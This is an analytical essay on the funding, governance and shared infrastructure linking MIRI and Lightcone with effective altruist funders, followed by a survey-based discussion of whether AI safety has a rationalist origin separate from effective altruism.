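Moskovitz's personal gift is different because he had also funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. From 2016 to early 2026, MIRI received about $71.8M in contributions. Good Ventures and other funders close to Moskovitz supplied around $13.3M of this, or 19%, through Open Philanthropy. Adding his $10M brings the share to 32%, more than the anonymous investor's 22%.

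The index for the whole period is at least 0.11 with Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy treated as separate donors and at least 0.16 with them treated as one, which is equivalent to about six equal donors instead of nine. The combined figure is better for judging financial independence, since MIRI could lose support from both at once.

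## Staff, software and grant funds shared with effective altruism

Besides donating, effective altruists could influence MIRI and Lightcone by sitting on their boards, employing the same people or owning software they need. Such a link gives one side power only if it can withhold something the other can't easily replace. By that standard, effective altruists have little power over MIRI or Lightcone apart from their money, and several of the links give rationalists a say in effective altruist projects.

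### Boards and leaders

MIRI's *Team* lists five directors in 2026. The latest board on public record for Lightcone dates from January 2025.

| Director | Board | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Co-founder of MIRI |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | President of MIRI |
| Anna Salamon | MIRI | President of CFAR |
| Edwin Evans | MIRI | Donor and former chairman |
| Blake Borgeson | MIRI | Donor and co-founder of a drug company |
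| Oliver Habryka | Lightcone | Chief executive of Lightcone, manager at the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Matthew Gray | Lightcone | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Lightcone | Co-author of *AI 2027* |

No EA organisation is publicly known to have the right to appoint any of the directors. Two of MIRI's directors work for MIRI, two are donors, and Salamon runs another rationalist charity. MIRI's page *Blake Borgeson* names his company as Recursion Pharmaceuticals. Malo Bourgon is MIRI's chief executive but has no board seat.

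MIRI's two top managers did not come from EA organisations either. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Bourgon joined in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering, and Soares had been a software engineer at Google.

Habryka was Lightcone's only voting director in 2024, according to its tax return for that year, republished by Siviq. In January 2025 he selected and approved Gray and Kokotajlo as independent directors. Kokotajlo's team paid Lightcone for the *AI 2027* website.

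Two directors can outvote Habryka. But according to the return, Lightcone's members had the power to elect directors, and Habryka was the only member with a vote. If that is still true, he could probably replace the board. EA organisations therefore have no formal control over Lightcone, and few other people could overrule Habryka.

### Habryka's work for effective altruist organisations

Of the eight directors, Habryka has the best-documented career in effective altruism. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* he writes that he ran the first EA Global, the movement's main conference, and led the team that made it an annual series with thousands of attendees. He applied what he had learned to the design of Lighthaven, which has many small nooks because people at ordinary conferences end up standing in hallways in groups of 20 or more.

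Habryka also helps decide which projects receive money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists. He spent 10–20% of his time on this in the five years to late 2024, and he was still an active fund manager in December 2025. His EA Forum account is now deactivated.

This position gives a rationalist some control over an EA fund, but it has also cost Lightcone money. As of late 2024, Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, because both were part of EA Funds and Habryka thought his conflict of interest would be too difficult to handle. He was confident that both would have judged Lightcone favourably if he had never been involved.

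The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that MIRI had received over $670,000 from EA Funds by July 2022, less than 5% of what Open Philanthropy had given it by then. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund when it gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, but it is not clear whether he took part in the decision. MIRI could have replaced sums of this size fairly easily.

### The Infrastructure Fund's grant

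Lightcone's policy of avoiding EA Funds had changed by mid-2025, when the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it a grant. Habryka was a manager of a different fund, which may have made the conflict of interest easier to handle.

Habryka did not give the size of the grant in his account of the year. Lightcone received about $3.1M in donations, including roughly $2M from its winter fundraiser and at least $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn. If those figures cover the same period, the grant was at most about $700,000.

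Habryka expected no second grant from the fund's new leaders at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), although they had not yet refused him anything. His prediction is plausible because CEA has relied on large grants funded by Good Ventures. Its staff might avoid a grantee that Good Ventures had rejected, even if nobody told them to.

The Infrastructure Fund had some power over Lightcone in 2025, because without the fund's money Lightcone might have needed an expensive loan to pay its overdue interest on Lighthaven, but Habryka planned the following year's budget without money from the fund. The merger's larger effect may be that one of the few EA funders willing to support Lightcone now belongs to an organisation with more reason to be cautious.

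### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund moved in the opposite direction. Members of the Long-Term Future Fund set it up in 2024 to focus on catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2025 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a programme of Lightcone. Caleb Parikh kept a large role in running it, and Lightcone planned to contribute staff time and help it grow.

Lightcone's board is now legally responsible for the fund, much as CFAR's board used to be for Lightcone. That doesn't allow Lightcone to spend the fund's money on LessWrong or Lighthaven, because a charity generally has to use donations for the purpose it raised them for, and people give to this fund so that it will make grants.

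The move still gives Lightcone more influence over who receives money for AI safety. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund each planned to put about $2M into the first round of Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's funding platform. Habryka would be one of the managers of one fund and head both the charity that houses the other and the platform both were using. At the platform's standard 3% fee, Lightcone would earn about $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund's share.

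Separate evaluators and recusals could limit this conflict of interest. But an EA fund that disliked how Lightcone ran the platform could make its grants directly, as it did before.

### Events, offices and recruits

Lightcone has also influenced how EA organisations work. Habryka's funding appeal on Manifund describes the Sanity & Survival Summit, a 2021 retreat run by his team, where participants worked from written memos instead of talks. He says CEA's last two Existential Security Summits and the last three EA Coordination Forums used the same structure. Lightcone also designed much of the office space at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, and wrote the software that controls access to it.

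In December 2021 Lightcone brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI alignment and rationality. Some later worked at CEA and Open Philanthropy. Around the same time, Lightcone began taking responsibility for the success of effective altruism as well as the rationalist community. Habryka interviewed more than 15 people about FTX's collapse and both communities' part in it.

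All of this comes from a fundraising appeal, so Habryka had a reason to emphasise Lightcone's importance. The influence is also weak, because CEA can keep running conferences with memos whether or not Lightcone approves, and former students don't owe Lightcone anything.

### The code behind LessWrong and the EA Forum

The EA Forum has used LessWrong's software for most of its history. Its earlier site began as a fork of the original LessWrong code, a copy that its programmers could change separately. LessWrong's code was itself a fork of Reddit's. After Habryka's team rewrote LessWrong in 2017, the EA Forum switched to the new software too. In the comments under *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, someone from the EA Forum thanked the LessWrong team and said the Forum "wouldn't exist as it does without you".

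At first CEA kept its own copy of LessWrong's code and brought in changes every couple of weeks. In 2021 the two teams merged their copies into one codebase, which they named Forum Magnum. Lightcone's programmers worked on LessWrong and CEA's worked on the EA Forum, with no separate team maintaining the shared code. Either team could restrict a new feature to its own site. Other groups also adopted the code, including the Progress Forum and a forum for users of Sam Harris's meditation app.

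Lightcone and CEA each paid their own programmers. Lightcone's Manifund appeal budgeted $1.3M a year for LessWrong's core staff and $0.1M for hosting and software. *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* put the staff budget of CEA's Online Team, which spent most of its time on the EA Forum, at about $960,000 a year. Actual staff costs were lower because some employees chose to take less than their full salary.

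The arrangement never gave Lightcone much power over CEA. The code is open source, so CEA could have kept using and changing its version even if Lightcone had closed or the two had fallen out. CEA would have lost Lightcone's regular improvements, which matters more to a small team.

The two sites' code is now diverging. In 2025 Lightcone spent about eight staff months reorganising LessWrong's code and moving it to the software framework its other projects use. CEA has started to move the EA Forum to a new codebase of its own. In *EA Forum update*, CEA explains that the old code slowed new features and fixes, that hosting was expensive and crashes took a long time to repair, and that it has far fewer resources for the Forum than before.

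One reader reported that the change had broken crossposting, which lets authors publish the same post on both sites. The reader said this happened because the new code lacked a feature that Forum Magnum still had. If that is right, the separation makes it a little harder for a post on one site to reach readers of the other, but doesn't threaten either site.

As far as software is concerned, either forum can therefore continue without the other. The EA Forum's future depends more on CEA's priorities. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), usage fell steadily in 2024 and then held roughly stable, while the Online Team gave the site a shrinking share of its resources. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the departing head of the team recalls wanting to invest in a small group of strong writers, which did not fit CEA's goals at the time. The main risk to LessWrong is that Lightcone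 runs out of money.

### Who controls the AI Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site for the kind of mathematical research MIRI did. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the trial version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. Lightcone's team wanted established researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to learn the field.

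Habryka estimates that in 2017 it took more than 200 hours to understand alignment research from public material, if it was possible at all, because so much of the discussion was private. He thinks 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough by 2020. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was less generous, writing that year that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post to it directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can comment or publish their own research, and moderators can promote suitable work to the Alignment Forum. Lightcone runs both sites, so its staff make the final decisions on membership and moderation. Individual donors and SFF now cover most of LessWrong's budget, which includes the Alignment Forum's costs. Open Philanthropy used to contribute, but EA organisations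 have no formal say in who may post.

Control of the site matters because many researchers publish alignment work nowhere else. Paul Christiano has his own blog on AI alignment but published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his best-known essays, only on the Alignment Forum. Lightcone could make some research much less visible, including research by people EA funders pay, by refusing members or demoting their work.

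Lightcone's moderators already make many decisions of this kind on LessWrong. The number of new posts more than tripled in 2025, and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Habryka also announced several prominent bans that year. In his December 2025 appeal, he quoted an earlier critic who also objected to the site's design. The critic thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink by giving votes different weights and letting authors moderate the comments under their own posts, and would have preferred good writers to start their own blogs.

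Researchers who feel shut out can start a blog or publish through journals and conferences. One of Lightcone's donors expected the site to matter less in future because there were now many other places to discuss advanced AI. These alternatives limit Lightcone's power over the field, though finding an audience that knows the subject is much harder than starting a blog.

A commenter on the December 2025 appeal suggested planning for a replacement AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. This would give an EA funder influence over a research venue through its budget. But researchers would have to be persuaded to move, and LessWrong already has their readers and most of the earlier discussion.

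## Whether AI safety has a rationalist origin separate from effective altruism

Rationalists run the main websites for research on AI alignment, and MIRI was studying the problem before effective altruism had a name. It is tempting to conclude that AI safety is a rationalist field that effective altruists later paid for. That conclusion combines three claims:

- rationalists were working on the dangers of AI before effective altruism existed
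- rationalists and effective altruists are distinct communities today
- the wider field of AI safety, including people at AI companies, universities and government bodies, descends from the rationalists and not from effective altruism.

Evidence that the rationalist community is older than effective altruism would not show whether the two later merged, or which of them recruited the researchers now working on AI safety. People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on all of them.

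### The case for a separate lineage

MIRI had been running for eleven years when effective altruism got its name. In 2001 MIRI published Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of how to give an AI good goals, and by 2009 his essays had attracted readers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Most of MIRI's early money also came from outside effective altruism.

The direction of influence is better evidence of a separate origin than the dates are. GiveWell declined to recommend MIRI in 2012, but Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later made AI risk one of its main causes, partly because of its conversations with MIRI. So effective altruism's largest funder got some of its concern about AI from rationalists, who had been arguing for years that AI was a serious risk.

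The dates are less decisive than they look, because they compare the founding of the rationalist movement with the naming of effective altruism. GiveWell started in 2007, and philosophers in Oxford launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Peter Singer made the moral argument behind much of effective altruism in 1972, long before Yudkowsky began writing. The rationalists were therefore earlier to worry about AI, but not to try to do as much good as possible.

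The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also an early writer on AI risk. In a 2002 paper, he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the threats to human survival, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years and employed Toby Ord, one of the founders of Giving What We Can. Rationalists and effective altruists both drew on Bostrom's work, which doesn't belong neatly to either community. Some of what looks like a rationalist origin may therefore be an older interest in the far future that the two communities shared.

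### The case against

LessWrong helped form effective altruism. Its users were debating which charities do the most good per dollar before the movement had a name, and Scott Alexander published a well-known essay on the subject there in 2010. Karnofsky posted his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute on the site, and Habryka ran the first EA Global before he revived LessWrong.

This history supports the claim that the rationalist origin is older, since LessWrong existed before effective altruism and helped to form it. But it also makes the two origins hard to call separate. If many of the same people took part in both from the start, effective altruism is partly an offshoot of the rationalist community.

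Rationalists and effective altruists also recruited together. Open Philanthropy funded CFAR's workshops mainly because they brought people into effective altruism or tied them more closely to it. Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* describes her team's goal as growing and supporting the pool of people "motivated and well-positioned" to work on longtermist priorities, so the team had no reason to care whether recruits came through academic philosophy or Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

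Open Philanthropy funded much of MIRI's expansion, and together with FTX it funded most of Lightcone's. Most people in AI safety joined as it grew from a few dozen people into a profession, and effective altruist donors paid for much of that growth. On this view, effective altruists turned a small research interest founded by rationalists into a field.

If AI safety has a rationalist origin separate from effective altruism, many of its researchers should have entered the field through Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong, without passing through an effective altruist organisation. Otherwise, most should have come through effective altruist groups and career advice, or through a mixture of rationalist and effective altruist routes.

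### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy collected the most detailed evidence on this in a survey between September and November 2020. Most of the 217 respondents were doing or considering work to protect humanity's long-term future. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only, and that most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good in their careers.

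Rose used four measures of influence. Two came from open questions about what in respondents' lives had most increased the good they expected to do, and answers could include a parent or a medical degree. The other two came from a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. Respondents rated each item and then named the three that had helped them most.

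Rose gave an influence 10 points for each respondent it had "helped a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped", with matching negative scores for harm. Respondents could choose the strongest rating only three times. Someone who thought LessWrong had helped them in one way and slightly hindered them in another could tick both, and Rose averaged the scores, so 3 and –1 became 1. He also weighted respondents by the expected value of their careers, a guess he called highly uncertain.

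Seven influences did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI did as well on some measures but worse on others. Three of the seven are effective altruist organisations, and only Yudkowsky's writings are clearly rationalist.

He wrote most of his best-known essays between 2006 and 2009, but the median respondent first met any of these ideas in about 2015. The essays were still drawing people in years later, and on these measures they did so about as effectively as organisations with paid staff. This is some of the best evidence linking the early rationalist readership to the later field.

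The list also split the rationalists' influence across several items. LessWrong appeared twice, once for the period before 2017 and once for after Habryka's team took over, and Yudkowsky's writing was a third item. CFAR and MIRI ran some programmes jointly, and Rose usually divided the credit for those equally between them. A ranking of single items can therefore understate what the rationalist community did as a whole. Effective altruism's influence was also split, among 80,000 Hours, the groups, the conferences and other items.

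The wording of the questions also affected the results. Local EA groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents answered freely, but fourth or seventh when respondents chose from the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named a listed item as a top influence after leaving it out of their free answers in favour of another item. Rose recommended weighting the four measures roughly equally and treating them all with some suspicion.

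### First contact and later influence

The first influence on a person's path into AI safety may not be the one that helped most, and a question about origins seems to be about the first. Suppose a student called Clara reads *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 16, joins her university's EA group at 19, gets career advice from 80,000 Hours at 21, and then takes a job in AI safety. Her first contact was with a rationalist story, but she might truthfully say that the group and the career advice did more to get her the job, so supporters of either lineage could cite her as an example.

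Open Philanthropy asked respondents how they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a phrase that covered rationality, Bostrom's work on extinction and sometimes futurism. The most common first contact was a friend, partner or relative. No one had introduced more than two respondents. If a friend had merely recommended Yudkowsky's fan fiction and the respondent then read all of it, Rose credited the fan fiction instead of the friend. A class at school or university accounted for about 4% of first contacts, more than either Bostrom's work or Slate Star Codex, Alexander's old blog.

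Bostrom's writing was the first contact for fewer than one respondent in 25, but it was among the strongest influences overall. People evidently found it after something else had made them curious, so a count of first contacts would miss most of its effect. The same is probably true of some of Yudkowsky's more technical essays.

A few respondents discovered the two communities separately. Rose noticed people remarking that they had come across LessWrong and GiveWell, for example, without knowing the two were connected. He went back and found that 13 of the 217 respondents described a similar experience, usually of discovering effective altruism separately from either rationality or Bostrom. He had not asked about this and suspected that the real number was much higher.

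The cases of those 13 people suggest that the communities looked different enough from outside that a newcomer could take them for unrelated projects. But all 13 were in the same survey, because by 2020 the same funder considered them promising.

### Who the survey left out

The sample is skewed towards effective altruists. Rose's respondents were much more engaged with the movement than those in that year's general survey of effective altruists, as he expected from how he had chosen them. Someone who had read LessWrong since 2009 and worked on alignment without ever meeting a grantmaker was unlikely to be invited.

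The survey can't show whether rationalists founded the field, because it largely missed the people who joined before the field had much funding. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers for people who had come to their attention since 2017, and Rose thought most of the influences the survey recorded had operated between 2015 and 2018, when Open Philanthropy was already an important funder. The survey also covered work on humanity's long-term future other than AI safety, which probably lowered the rationalists' share, since AI is the subject they have written about most.

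Finally, the sample missed people who had read about AI risk, disliked the community and left. This could make rationalist influences in particular look better than they were. Rose classed 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it, and respondents were more likely to report bad feelings about these ten, and harm from them, than they were for the other 24. There were exceptions, and some of the ten had a strong positive effect overall. But if people who stayed had mixed feelings about rationalist organisations, those who left may have felt more negatively about them.

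### The 2023 survey

In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, about 350 people considered many named items and then chose the four that had helped them most. The figures below come from *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which reproduces part of the list, with each count rounded to the nearest five. The percentages assume that all 350 answered.

| Influence | Mentions | Share of respondents |
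|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% |
| University groups | 90 | 26% |
| EA conferences | 70 | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 17% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% |
| LessWrong, without his writing | 40 | 11% |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 | 4% |

The first three rows total 285 mentions, and the three rationalist rows total 100. Mentions can't be converted directly into people because each respondent could choose up to four items. If nobody named both Yudkowsky and LessWrong, 85 respondents, or 24%, named one of them. If everyone who named LessWrong also named Yudkowsky, the figure is 13%. In both cases, most respondents named neither.

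That is a serious problem for the claim that the whole field came through the rationalist community. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that rationalists supplied a substantial minority of the people and many of the ideas. The survey measured who delivered the arguments for working on AI, and could easily miss where those arguments came from. For example, an 80,000 Hours adviser might persuade a client with arguments that began on LessWrong, and the client would then credit 80,000 Hours.

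It also has the same basic bias as the first survey, because Open Philanthropy again chose the respondents. In 2020, Rose advised readers mostly to ignore Open Philanthropy's own high ranking, since Open Philanthropy ran the survey, could see who had given each answer and had funded many of the other items. Its 60 mentions in 2023 probably deserve the same caution.

### How much the communities overlap

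Surveys of effective altruists show what the movement is like outside AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 16.3% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. Just over half said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Among those who joined in 2020, 15.2% first heard of the movement through podcasts, most of them apparently because of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. These newcomers had no obvious need to find effective altruism through LessWrong.

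Comparing the two surveys of 2020 gives the best available hint about AI safety in particular. A somewhat larger share of respondents in Open Philanthropy's survey than in the general survey of effective altruists had first arrived through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's fan fiction. Rationalist influence was therefore stronger among people working on the long-term future than in the movement as a whole, which fits the idea that rationalists gave effective altruism much of its interest in AI. But the samples differ in other ways, such as Open Philanthropy's respondents being far more likely to have studied at a leading university.

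Surveys of LessWrong's readers are harder to use. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 88 of the 184 people who were asked and answered had also taken that year's survey of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog. This shows a large overlap with another rationalist readership, but it doesn't measure the overlap with effective altruism, because Alexander has many readers in both communities. The number of people taking LessWrong's survey also fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022. Those who still take it are probably the most devoted readers, who are likely to read other rationalist sites too.

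Website traffic is indirect evidence that the rationalist and effective altruist readerships have diverged. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka attributes LessWrong's 2023 peak largely to the release of ChatGPT and two of Yudkowsky's articles. He thinks FTX's collapse hurt LessWrong much less than it hurt 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum. If so, readers did not treat a scandal in effective altruism as a reason to leave LessWrong. Habryka gave this as an impression in a fundraising post, but the EA Forum's usage did fall steadily during 2024.

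Good Ventures also stopped funding rationalist community work while continuing to support AI safety, which required telling the two apart. But at the end of 2025, Alexander still described Lightcone as an effective altruist charity. The two communities are therefore distinct today in their websites, their largest donors and some of their norms, but much less so in their members. Many people belong to both, though none of these surveys reliably measures how many.

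### Whether the wider field descends from the rationalists

Habryka argues for a broad rationalist influence mainly by pointing to the spread of rationalist ideas. He estimates that LessWrong has clearly had a heavy influence on the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He also points out that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. He traces the term to comments on LessWrong.

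His other examples are less clearly about LessWrong. Matt Clifford, a British technology investor who worked on the 2023 AI summit, visited China beforehand and was surprised that people there categorized the risks much as they would be categorized in "a LessWrong post or an EA Forum post". He did not know how much of the resemblance was due to either site. He also mentioned the two together, apparently without caring much about the difference, so his remark is poor evidence for a rationalist origin over an effective altruist one.

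A few researchers do describe a direct path from rationalist writing to AI safety. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says a major reason he came to work on Paul Christiano's research was an explanation of it that Alex Zhu published on LessWrong in 2018. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, says he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of a single post by Yudkowsky. His guess is based on occasional conversations with newcomers and looks far too high compared with the 2023 survey, in which only about one in eight respondents put any of Yudkowsky's writing in their top four. However, the survey may have reached few of these newcomers, since it took place around the end of that period.

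Christiano's career shows why it is hard to trace AI safety to a single community, since he built on MIRI's mathematics and also advised Open Philanthropy. A history that left out either community would be incomplete. Habryka holds both partly responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

People who entered AI safety more recently may not fit either lineage. After FTX's collapse, effective altruists discussed how far to promote individual causes separately from their movement. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports a survey in which nearly all respondents agreed that Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community projects generously. They also wanted funders to keep paying the organisers of EA groups. A student who joins an AI safety club under such a policy might attend events funded by effective altruist donors, discuss ideas that Yudkowsky or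 Bostrom wrote down twenty years ago, and identify with neither effective altruism nor rationalism.

AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 375 people in all to compare alignment researchers with the broader effective altruist community. Comparing the two groups is sensible now, even though some people belong to both. Open Philanthropy's second survey covered influences only up to early 2023, so it mostly misses people who became interested in AI safety after ChatGPT made the subject front-page news. Some of them will have learned about the danger from a newspaper, a university course or their own work on AI before hearing of either LessWrong or effective altruism.
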